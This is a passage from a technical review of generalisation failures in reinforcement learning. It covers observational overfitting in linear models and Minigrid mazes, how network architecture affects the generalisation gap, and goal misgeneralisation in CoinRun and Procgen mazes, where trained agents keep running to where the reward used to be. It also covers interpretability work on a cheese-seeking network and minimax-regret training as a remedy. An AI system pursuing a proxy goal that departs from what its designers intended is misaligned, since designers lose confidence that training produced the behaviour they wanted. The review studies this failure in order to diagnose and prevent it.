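Here, s is the hidden state and θ identifies the level. The function f produces the part of the image that looks the same in every level for a given state, such as Sonic, the enemies and the platforms. The function g_θ produces the part that varies by level, such as the clouds and textures, and h combines the two. The rules and rewards are the same in every level.

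Both parts depend on the state, so g is not random noise. Within one level, g can contain all the information the agent needs, but each level encodes that information differently. Earlier experiments had often changed the background without tying it to the agent's progress. Song and colleagues deliberately tie it to progress, because an agent can learn in training to rely on a background that predicts the right action.

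Levels in this model differ only in g, so a policy that ignores g earns the same return in every level. Any generalisation gap in the model must therefore come from using g. In the Sonic levels themselves, a gap could have other causes.

Bertoin and Rachelson object to treating each level of a game as a separate environment. They argue that all the levels belong to a single decision process and that training covers only some of its states and images. Their view changes the definition of the generalisation gap, but not the reason an agent fails. They also use the term "observational overfitting" more loosely than its original definition, applying it to tests with new layouts.

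### One training level and many optimal policies

Song and colleagues work out the model for linear policies. In the simplest case, the state is a single number s, such as a cart's distance from its target. The agent makes one move a and receives a penalty of ½(s + a)². The best move is a = −s, which brings the cart to the target and makes the penalty zero.

The agent sees s in two forms. The f part is s itself. The g part is a list of p numbers, obtained by multiplying s by each entry of a list u. Every level has its own random list, whose squared entries add up to 1. A linear policy has one weight k for the f part and a list of weights w for the g part:

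a = −(k + w·u)s

The dot product w·u multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The policy is perfect in this level whenever k + w·u = 1. One family of solutions is

k = α, w = (1 − α)u

for any number α, since u·u = 1. At α = 1 the policy uses only f, at α = 0 it uses only g, and all of these policies have zero cost in training.

In a new level with a different list v, the move becomes

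a = −(α + (1 − α)u·v)s

Two long random lists have almost nothing in common. With p = 1,000, u·v is typically about 0.03 in size and is as often negative as positive. The g part therefore contributes almost nothing useful, and the cart stops short. Averaged over new levels, the cost as a fraction of the cost of not moving at all is

(1 − α)²(1 + 1/p)

This is zero only at α = 1. With an even split, it is about 25% of what it is when the agent doesn't move, and a policy that uses only g does slightly worse than not moving. In the full version, s is a list of numbers and the agent acts repeatedly, but the same family of solutions appears.

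### Why gradient descent keeps the g part

Let e = 1 − k − w·u be the policy's remaining error in the training level. With a step size η (eta), each step of gradient descent makes these changes:

k increases by ηe

w increases by ηe·u

Both corrections contain the same e, so they shrink together and stop once the training error is zero. If all weights start at zero, they end at k = ½ and w = ½u, the same even split as in the poster and obstacle example.

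Random starting weights make generalisation worse. Suppose w starts with a component r for which r·u = 0. In the training level, r has no effect on the agent's moves, so gradient descent never corrects it. In a new level, r·v is generally not zero, so r pushes the cart in an arbitrary direction.

Additional levels help because a single w has to work with several different lists. Song and colleagues prove an exact formula for m training levels whose lists have no overlap. When the weights start at zero, f receives a share m/(m + 1) of the total weight, and the cost in new levels, again as a fraction of not moving, is

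(1 + m/p)/(m + 1)²

With p = 1,000, this falls from 25% with one level to 0.8% with ten. Leftover random weights are harder to remove, and in this one-number version they disappear almost completely only when there are about as many training levels as entries in the g part.

According to the formula, a larger g does not make the even split any worse in the one-step task. The square-root growth mentioned earlier appeared only in experiments with the full, repeated task, where quadrupling the number of g inputs roughly doubled the gap. Song and colleagues suggest that gradient descent reaches worse solutions in that task, but they do not prove the relationship.

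Penalising large weights, especially in the first layer, also reduced the gap. Song and colleagues give this result little importance because in their model g always reaches the policy through the same inputs, which makes it easy to suppress. In a real game, irrelevant scenery and important objects can appear at the same pixels.

### Training on g alone

Song and colleagues next replaced the lists with images. They took the state of a simulated control task, such as a swimming robot's joint positions and velocities, and passed it through networks with random weights to produce an abstract picture. One half of the picture came from f and the other from g. They compared NatureCNN, IMPALA and IMPALA-LARGE, a deeper version of IMPALA. IMPALA-LARGE generalised best and NatureCNN worst.

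They then removed the f half. No single policy can decode the g half of every possible level, so an agent can succeed only by memorising its training levels. With a linear control task underneath, the results were:

| Network | Number of weights | Levels it could memorise | Levels it could not memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | none in the test | 2 |

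The largest network memorised least, which Song and colleagues describe as counterintuitive. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had earlier found in maze experiments that networks with more weights memorised more. Song and colleagues attribute their result to implicit regularisation, meaning that a network's design can favour some solutions over others even when the training objective does not.

The comparison is more informative about network design than about size. IMPALA has only 4% more weights than NatureCNN, yet it failed at five levels while NatureCNN managed 30. The deeper networks may also have been harder to train on these artificial images. That would explain why IMPALA-LARGE could not fit even two levels, but not why it generalised best when f was present.

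### Network size and architecture

The ranking of the three networks matched earlier results on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) had found that IMPALA generalised better than NatureCNN for every number of training levels tried. A deeper and wider version of IMPALA did better still, but enlarging it further brought diminishing returns.

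Song and colleagues extended the comparison to 16 networks, most of them designed to classify photographs, and trained each on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen reached the maximum training score of 10, but their test scores ranged from 3 to 6.5. Inception-ResNet-v2, a large image classifier, scored highest, ahead of IMPALA-LARGE, which scored 5.5. Size alone did not explain the ranking, since ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5.

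In a separate CoinRun experiment, larger fully connected networks also performed better. These agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so the improvement may come more from better learning in general than from reduced memorisation.

Research on image classification soon showed that larger networks can also make spurious features more harmful. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) studied datasets in which the background usually matches the label. The researchers gave extra weight to the few images where it does not, which should discourage reliance on the background, but larger models still did worse on those images. This is possibly because a large network can memorise the few exceptions and keep using the background for everything else.

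Larger networks did help in the Procgen games. Cobbe and colleagues multiplied the channels in IMPALA's layers by two and by four, which gave the networks roughly 4 and 16 times as many weights, and the larger networks generalised better across the 16 games. NatureCNN almost completely failed to train.

More recent work has examined where the additional weights go. IMPALA's last convolutional layer outputs a grid of features, which the network flattens into a list and passes to a fully connected layer. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that enlarging only the connection between the flattened features and the fully connected layer hurt performance about as much as enlarging the whole network.

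Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, noticed the same weak point through a programming mistake. They had accidentally removed most of the weights from the layer after the flattening step, and the agent still performed well. That layer holds 84% of the weights in the standard network. They replaced the flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each feature to its average over the whole image. Their largest network of this kind scored 17% higher on unseen Procgen levels than the largest IMPALA network they tested, and had 35% fewer weights.

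Image resolution also affects how the two designs compare. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, tested both at several widths and resolutions. On unseen levels, the pooled network's best score was 0.674 and IMPALA's was 0.527, where 1 is optimal play. At the greatest width, raising the resolution from 48 to 112 pixels a side reduced the pooled network's generalisation gap from about 0.3 to 0.23, while IMPALA's gap persisted.

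These later results support Song and colleagues' view that architecture affects generalisation, but not a general rule that larger networks generalise better. They also do not show how much of the improvement comes from ignoring irrelevant scenery, because Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance. Average pooling discards much of the information about where a feature appears, which may make a cloud's position harder to use as a cue. Some of that information remains, because convolutional layers can encode position using the edges of the image.

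## A maze where the door's colour gives away its position

Hüyük and colleagues measured how much of the loss comes from the encoder and how much from the decision head in their Minigrid maze with the coloured door. This measurement is missing for Sonic, which is a much larger environment. Only the door's colour, an irrelevant feature, changes between training and test, so the test fits the strict definition of observational overfitting.

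The maze is a 3 × 3 grid. A wall with a locked door separates the agent from a goal square, and the agent has to pick up a key, unlock the door and go through. The door is equally likely to be at the north end, the centre or the south end of the wall. In training, the key and door are red when the door is at the north end, green when it is in the centre and blue when it is at the south end. In testing, they are always grey.

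An agent can solve the training mazes by locating the door or by memorising one route for each colour. Three colours and three positions make nine combinations, but training includes only three, so an agent that relies on colour alone never fails in the training mazes.

### What the network receives

The "image" in this experiment is a grid of 7 × 7 tiles, each described by three numbers for the type of object, its colour and its state. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* assigns 4 to doors and 2 to the locked state, and its colour codes include 0 for red, 1 for green, 2 for blue and 5 for grey. A locked door at the north end is therefore (4, 0, 2) in training, while a locked door anywhere in the test is (4, 5, 2). The object code still identifies it as a door, but the colour code is far outside the range for doors in training. If a weight in the first layer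 multiplies the colour code, a grey door produces two and a half times the signal of a blue one.

The encoder has three convolutional layers and turns these 147 numbers into 64. A decision head with one hidden layer of 64 units then chooses the action. Describing a maze with three door positions takes far fewer than 64 numbers, so the encoder can easily represent both the door's position and its colour. Hüyük and colleagues trained each agent with PPO for 50,000 time steps, tested it on 1,024 episodes and repeated the process five times.

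### Hiding the door or its colour

To control which features an agent could use, the researchers placed a fixed filter in front of the network and counted it as part of the encoder. The filter stayed in place in both training and testing. They compared three main agents:

- The unfiltered agent received the maze as it was.
- The false-door agent received a maze with extra doors in the same colour as the real one, so only the colour indicated which door was real.
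- The all-grey agent received a maze in which the key and door were always grey, so it had to use the door's position.

An appendix adds two more extreme agents, Blind and OneHot. Blind has both filters, so it receives neither the position nor the colour. OneHot receives a separate code for every combination of object and colour. The table gives the mean regrets, with the standard deviation over five runs. Rewards are scaled so that regret is at most 1.

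| Agent | Training regret | Generalisation regret | Recognition part | Decision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 0.911 ± 0.171 | 0.264 ± 0.388 | 0.647 ± 0.365 |
| False doors | 0.070 ± 0.126 | 0.837 ± 0.157 | 0.607 ± 0.227 | 0.230 ± 0.217 |
| All grey | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |
| Blind | 0.279 ± 0.121 | 0.279 ± 0.121 | 0.256 ± 0.101 | 0.023 ± 0.028 |
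| OneHot | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 0.968 ± 0.059 | 0.536 ± 0.342 | 0.432 ± 0.297 |

The unfiltered agent had almost no regret in training but lost about 91% of the achievable return in the test. More of this loss was decision regret than recognition regret, so Hüyük and colleagues call the agent's representation over-specific. The false-door agent lost nearly as much, but more of its loss was recognition regret, so they call its representation under-specific.

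The all-grey agent's perfect result shows that the task is easy to learn from the door's position. It is weak evidence about generalisation, because the filter makes the training and test mazes identical.

Both failing agents did worse than a simple mistake about colour would explain. An agent that treated grey as blue and always went to the south door would still succeed in a third of the mazes, for a regret of about 0.67. The two agents' average regrets were 0.911 and 0.837, which suggests that in many runs the agent failed to open even one of the three doors reliably.

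### How consistent the unfiltered agent's failure is

The unfiltered agent is over-specific on average, but not in every run. Its recognition regret has a mean of 0.264 and a standard deviation of 0.388 over five runs. Assuming that none of the five values is clearly negative, at least one must be above 0.7. Total regret is at most 1, so decision regret in that run must have been below 0.3, which makes that agent under-specific.

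The total regret varies much less between runs than either of its parts, which is possible only if one part tends to be high when the other is low. The implied correlation between them is about −0.9. The agents therefore failed about equally badly in each run, but for different reasons. The average difference between the two parts is 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.33, so five runs are too few to establish which type of failure is more common. For the false-door agent, the difference is also 0.38, but the standard error is about 0.19, so its label is more reliable.

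Such variation is unsurprising when two solutions earn the same reward. All five unfiltered agents had the same training mazes, network design and algorithm, and differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness in training. One agent's behaviour may therefore be a poor predictor of how another agent trained the same way will behave.

### Why the agent with least information lost least

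Blind lost 0.279 in the test, about a third of what the unfiltered and false-door agents lost, although it received less information than either. It could never tell which door was real, so it had to learn to reach the goal without knowing, presumably by trying different doors. This somewhat lowered its return in training but worked equally well on grey mazes. The other agents had no reason to learn to search, because they always had a reliable cue in training.

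The researchers must have measured Blind's generalisation regret of 0.279 against an agent that can see the door. Blind's filters make the training and test mazes identical, so a new Blind agent trained in the test environment would do no better than the old one, and comparing the two would give a regret of about zero.

Comparing Blind with the false-door agent shows how much of the false-door agent's failure the researchers built in. Both agents receive exactly the same images in the test, because the mazes are already grey and Blind's second filter has no colour left to remove. With a new head, Blind's encoder has a regret of 0.256, so at most about that much regret is unavoidable with those images. The false-door agent's encoder, however, has a recognition regret of 0.607.

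The remaining 0.35 must come from what happened in training. An encoder trained only on coloured doors may respond so badly to grey ones that it also loses other information, such as where the agent or the key is. Or the new head may have trained badly on an unfamiliar representation. In either case, the false-door filter guarantees some of the recognition regret the researchers measured, but not most of it.

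### A separate code for every coloured object

In the standard encoding, a red door and a grey door have the same object code, so what the network learns about one can carry over to the other. OneHot instead gives each combination of object and colour its own input, which is 1 if the combination is present on a tile and 0 otherwise, so a red door has no more in common with a grey door than with a green key.

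The input for "grey door" is always 0 during training, so gradient descent leaves its weights at their random starting values. The encoder therefore responds arbitrarily to a grey door at test time.

This may explain why OneHot does not fit its label of "extremely over-specific". An encoder with separate responses for red, green and blue doors keeps too much detail in training. Because it doesn't share responses across colours, it also has no learned response to a grey door, so it may supply too little detail in the test. A random response can still carry some information about the door's position, which would explain why a new head recovered part of the loss.

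### Measuring which mazes an encoder treats as the same

The researchers also examined the representations directly. They combined the three door positions with all four colours to make 12 mazes, of which three occur in training, three in the test and six in neither. They ran each agent in every maze and recorded the encoder's outputs along the way. For two outputs z and z′, each a list of 64 numbers, the Euclidean distance is

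distance = √((z₁ − z′₁)² + (z₂ − z′₂)² + … + (z₆₄ − z′₆₄)²)

Averaging this distance over the outputs from one maze and those from another gives one number for each pair of mazes. A small number means that the encoder produces similar outputs in both. An encoder suited to the task would give small distances between mazes with the same door position, whatever their colour, and larger distances between mazes with different door positions.

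The all-grey agent has exactly this pattern. The false-door agent has the opposite pattern: it distinguishes colours but not positions. For the unfiltered agent, only the distance from a maze to itself is small. Its encoder gives different outputs for a red and a green door in the same place, and the grey mazes are even further from the rest. OneHot's pattern is like the unfiltered agent's, but even more extreme.

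For the filtered agents, these results follow largely from the design, since the encoder must produce the same outputs for two mazes that the filter makes identical. The result for the unfiltered agent is more informative, because its encoder could have ignored colour but did not. It also suggests that the old head fails because the encoder's output for a grey door at the north end is not close to its output for the red door that the head learned to handle.

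Measuring distances between encoder outputs requires no training in the test environment, but it does not show how much return the agent loses. The distances also depend on both the maze's appearance and the agent's behaviour. An agent that gets stuck in the grey mazes spends its time in different places from one that reaches the goal, so the images its encoder receives differ in more than colour. Comparing encoder outputs for the same position of agent, key and door under each colour would avoid this problem.

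### Shrinking the representation

If an encoder passes on too much detail, an obvious remedy is to make its representation smaller. Hüyük and colleagues tried this with the unfiltered agent, reducing the number of channels in the last convolutional layer in steps from 64 to 1. Each channel in this network supplies one number, so the representation shrank from 64 numbers to 1.

Decision regret fell as the representation became smaller, as they had hoped, but recognition regret rose and generalisation regret did not improve overall. They attribute this to the narrow encoders keeping the colour of the key and door and dropping the position. Colour alone still works perfectly in training, where either feature is enough.

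Colour may be favoured when space is short because it may be easier to extract. It is a single number that appears on both the key and the door, and it stays the same as the agent moves. The door's place in the image changes, because Minigrid's usual view moves and turns with the agent. The stronger signal likewise gained more weight in the example of the poster and the obstacle.

The shrinking experiment gives better evidence than the filters do that ordinary training can produce an under-specific representation. The false-door agent had no access to the door's position, so its encoder could not have learned it, whereas the narrow encoders received the unaltered maze and could have kept the position. But the regrets show only that the narrow encoders lost something the grey mazes require. A distance matrix for these encoders, or a probe trained to predict the door's position from their outputs,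 would test whether colour replaced position. PPO's instability with very narrow encoders may also have inflated the estimated recognition regret.

Total regret did not improve, so the remedy mostly moved the loss from decision regret to the other column. The fall in decision regret is therefore not a partial success either. If a narrower encoder loses information, the best new head does worse, and its lead over the old head shrinks even though the old head has not improved.

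Hüyük and colleagues found that recognition regret rose only marginally as the representation shrank from 64 channels to 16, and more sharply below that. They infer that 16 channels can hold everything the task requires, and suggest fixing the size there and dealing with irrelevant features by other means. An agent with 16 channels still fails on grey doors, but a new head can recover most of the lost performance, so the information needed to teach the agent to ignore colour is still there. The figure of 16 applies only to this maze and network.

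### When colour does not reveal the layout

An earlier Minigrid experiment also changed an object's colour at test time, but there the colour did not indicate the maze's layout. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) trained agents on 48 small mazes, half with red keys and half with green ones, then tested them with grey keys because Minigrid's code for grey is the furthest from those for red and green. PPO's average reward fell by about 15%, from 0.94 to 0.80 ± 0.12, compared with a 91% loss for the unfiltered agent in the coloured-door maze.

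This suggests that most of the performance loss in the coloured-door maze comes from the link between colour and position, rather than just from an unfamiliar code. The comparison is rough because Sonar and colleagues also used many more training mazes, which would itself discourage memorisation.

Their own method reached 0.85 ± 0.03 with grey keys. It trains a separate policy for each training colour, and the agent acts on the average of their outputs. Training adjusts the policies in turn, each to increase the reward that this averaged policy earns on its own colour. The aim is a policy that is optimal for every colour and so does not depend on colour. The method also helped on the linear control task of Song and colleagues. With 1,000 level-specific inputs and ten training levels, it reduced the cost on new levels from 68.8 to 43.2, compared with 32.1 for a policy given the true state.

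Hüyük and colleagues suggest this kind of method for over-specific representations, but it would probably not be enough in their maze. Sonar and colleagues require the training groups to differ in ways that leave the best actions unchanged. In the coloured-door maze, a change from red to green also moves the door. A policy that goes north for red, to the centre for green and south for blue is optimal for every training colour, so the method would not rule it out. The method would need some training mazes that break this pairing of colour and position.

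## Mazes and CoinRun: an agent that goes where the reward used to be

In the coloured-door maze, many agents could not reliably open any door once the doors turned grey. By contrast, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that fail even though they can still avoid obstacles and find their way through unfamiliar levels. These agents go to where the reward used to be.

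Langosco and colleagues modified several Procgen games and trained agents with PPO, usually on 100,000 generated levels. This is far more than is standard for Procgen, so an agent has to learn general skills to do well. But in those levels, the reward always appeared in the same place or alongside the same feature.

### The coin and the cheese

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

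In the Maze game, the agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it was put elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner.

These tests change the starting state but not the artwork, so they fall outside the strict definition of observational overfitting. But the ambiguity is the same as with the poster and the obstacle, because "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward in every training level.

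An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up whenever it lies on the agent's route, so success rates alone are misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a CoinRun agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved right, choosing at random whether to run on the level, jump or press down, got it in 55.50%.

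Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent's small lead comes from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. They also show a level in which the agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would miss an invisible coin, and their agent missed the real coin less often. The agent may therefore be weakly attracted to the coin, but this has little effect on its behaviour.

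The same paper includes a game where the misleading cue is something the agent needs to get the reward. The agent earns points only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key it has collected. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

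### A yellow gem or a red line

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues removed position as a cue by training the mouse on mazes with a yellow diagonal line in a random place. They then tested it on mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the line blocked the way to the gem).

Training does not determine which choice is correct, because reaching a yellow line satisfies both "reach yellow things" and "reach lines". Choosing the gem is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines.

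Later work found that shape generally influenced such agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what the earlier results might suggest. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring in small mazes. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

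*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links an agent's apparent preference for shape to the colour channel through which it detects its goal. A screen image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. If a network detects the yellow line through the green channel, it will register a yellow gem but may hardly register a red line. In that case the agent is not weighing colour against shape. The paper also found that agents trained with different random seeds can behave differently on unfamiliar objects. The 89% figure is therefore best read as a result about one pair of objects, not as a general preference for colour.

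### Competence without the intended goal

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, a term they took from Rohin Shah and colleagues. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than the reward it trained on. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. In their conference slides, they illustrate a capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose images have altered contrast.

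Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is heading for some goal, or that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the goal explanation than under the fixed-rule one.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. When a path led efficiently to the goal's old location, it was about eight million times as probable under the goal-directed explanation as under the fixed rule. When a path wandered at random until it met a memorised route, goal-directed behaviour had a probability of only 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun and the mazes relies on observing the agents' behaviour.

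Brown and Young provide a more practical test of whether an agent's choices are consistent enough to describe as pursuing a goal. They gave each object a score s and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining ones, so the agents were not choosing erratically. Most of them had trained on one object and then on another, and features of the first object still attracted them after the second stage, which shows that training an agent on a new reward does not necessarily erase what it learned to pursue under the old one.

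### The actor and the critic learn different things

Langosco and colleagues also examined the two heads of the CoinRun agent separately. They collected 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and recorded the critic's prediction of future reward for each. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that most affected the prediction highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

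They then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's prediction of reward peaked just before the wall, where the coin would normally be. If the actor sought out the situations where the critic predicts the most reward, the agent would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. The actor had instead learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall.

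The actor and critic can disagree because the critic's predictions influence the actor's training but aren't used to choose actions. In training, moving right was nearly always a good choice, and the episode ended at the coin, so the actor never had to learn what to do beyond the wall. The critic had to predict reward, and the end wall was useful for this because an agent beside it was almost certain to get the coin, while one at the start of a level might still die.

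Langosco and colleagues conclude that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one. Inspecting the critic therefore does not reliably predict what the actor will do.

The actor and critic heads share a convolutional encoder. The critic's output changes at the wall, so the shared representation must contain some information about the wall, and the actor's failure to stop there cannot be due to an encoder that omits it. The same reasoning does not work for the coin, because the representation might include the coin even if the critic's output does not depend on it.

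### Is the cheese missing from the representation or ignored?

Goal misgeneralisation and capability failure differ in how the agent behaves, whereas recognition and decision regret differ in which part of the network is responsible for a loss. A mouse that runs past the cheese may have an encoder that omits the cheese or a decision head that does not act on it, and its path looks the same either way. Retraining only the head in mazes with cheese everywhere, as in Hüyük and colleagues' procedure, would show which part is responsible. Langosco and colleagues did not do this, but other researchers have since examined the networks directly.

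In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During its training, the cheese was placed at random within the top right 5 × 5 squares of a 25 × 25 grid. The researchers tested the agent in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner split at a square they call the decision square.

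The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it did not simply run to the corner. It was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the corner or many steps from the decision square. Mini and colleagues used these two distances, along with the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, to predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

The researchers attach some importance to the straight-line distance, because an ideal maze-solver's choices would depend only on the number of steps. They infer that visual closeness to the cheese activates the mouse's pursuit of it. The evidence is thin, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy by only 0.7 points, and its estimated effect reverses when the regression includes three more distances.

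#### Altering the channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the image has become 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues compared these channels while moving the cheese around a maze, and found 11 in which high values followed the cheese. To test whether these 11 channels affect behaviour, they replaced the channels' values with those from a different maze and checked whether the mouse's most likely action at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's location, though they also carry some other information.

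The researchers could also steer the mouse by raising a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 at that layer. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route to a target. It averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.647 per step, the mouse would have only about a 1% chance of taking ten correct steps in a row, so the control is far from complete, although a mouse can take a wrong step and still arrive. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also carry its location.

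Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's values at that layer with and without cheese in the same maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the layer's values as the mouse moved made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In many mazes, the subtraction had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. Adding the vector did not make the mouse pursue cheese more, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. These results suggest the vector mainly represents where the cheese is, rather than how strongly the mouse is drawn to it.

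#### What the maze and CoinRun networks retain

The maze network evidently represents cheese outside the region where it trained, but the mouse still sometimes goes to the corner. A new decision head might therefore recover much of the lost return, which would make the loss mainly decision regret. This is only an inference, because the channels that represent the cheese are in the middle of the network, and later layers could lose some of the information before it reaches the head.

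The label "over-specific" would be an awkward fit for this network even if retraining confirmed it. In the coloured-door maze, an ideal encoder could discard the door's colour. But the mouse needs to know its own position and the layout of the walls, and it can use the same information to find the top right corner, so nothing obvious could be removed from the representation to prevent the mistake.

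CoinRun seems to be the opposite case. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) found signs that a PPO-trained agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, no new head on that encoder could learn to seek the coin, and the loss would be mainly recognition regret.

The agents' training plausibly explains the difference. The CoinRun agent never needed to locate the coin, because running to the end of the level always led to it. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied had to find cheese that could be in any of several squares. Mice trained with the cheese in a single square or a 2 × 2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares, which fits this explanation. However, nobody has reported whether those mice's networks detect cheese outside that area.

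Two agents that both run past the reward may therefore need different fixes. Retraining the head could be enough for the mouse, but the CoinRun agent's encoder would have to learn to represent the coin.

### How many levels must break the link

The direct remedy is to train on some levels where the reward is in a different place. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further.

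The effect is large given how little reward was at stake. By Armstrong and colleagues' count, an agent that runs to the right still gets about 59% of randomly placed coins. Missing the rest in 2% of levels reduces its reward by at most 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8% of the achievable total, yet PPO still learned the better policy.

Varying the cheese's position helped much less. Langosco and colleagues trained mice with the cheese at random positions in a square region at the top right, which they enlarged from 1 × 1 to 16 × 16. As the region grew, the mice did better on mazes with cheese anywhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer earned the reward reliably.

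This is probably because another policy, going towards the top right and then looking for the cheese, still worked in all the training mazes. Enlarging the region where the cheese can appear makes this rule less precise but never contradicts it. In CoinRun, a coin near the start of a level directly contradicts the rule "run to the right", because an agent that follows it can miss the coin.

This cannot be the whole explanation. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent learned to collect coins anywhere. CoinRun may differ from the maze because of its viewpoint. Its view moves with the agent, so a nearby coin looks much the same in the middle of a level as near the end, whereas the maze's view is fixed, so cheese in the bottom left appears in a part of the image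 where the network has never seen it.

### Choosing training mazes by regret

A designer who knows that the coin's position is the problem can easily randomise it. But in a complicated environment, the levels that reveal a wrong goal may be rare and unknown. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use a training procedure that searches for these levels.

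Suppose that a share α of training mazes have the cheese away from the corner, and that returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner does as well as possible in the other mazes. In the worst case it gets nothing in the share α, so

average return of the corner policy ≥ best average return − α

Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best average return, and α is no greater than ε, it can stop at the corner policy. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, for example, ordinary training could produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. The argument proves only that this outcome is possible, and the 2% result in CoinRun shows that it need not happen.

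Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to minimise the largest regret in any level instead of maximising the average return:

choose the policy π that minimises the maximum over levels θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)]

Here V*(θ) is the best possible return in level θ, and V(π, θ) is the return of policy π in that level. The corner policy has large regret in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, however rare such mazes are. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the minimum worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the levels. The proof assumes the policy can observe the whole level, and the guarantee is weaker if it cannot.

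Regret works better here than choosing the levels with the lowest return. If walls completely enclose the cheese, every policy gets a return of zero, so choosing by lowest return favours impossible mazes. When the researchers tried this, about 80% of the stored mazes were impossible in most versions of the experiment. Choosing by highest regret does not favour these mazes, because no policy could do better on them and their regret is therefore zero.

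#### The experiments

The experiments used three simplified games based on those of Langosco and colleagues: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. The network received grids of yes-or-no values marking walls, cheese and other objects, so these results are more about the choice of training levels than about image recognition.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary random sampling of levels with two methods that favour levels with high regret. The first, prioritised level replay, stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on those. The second, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small random changes to the stored ones. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The researchers used either the highest return the agent had achieved there or the exact value from a program that solves the level.

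With random sampling, the mouse learned to pursue the cheese reliably only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of training mazes. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. ACCEL with exact regrets was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

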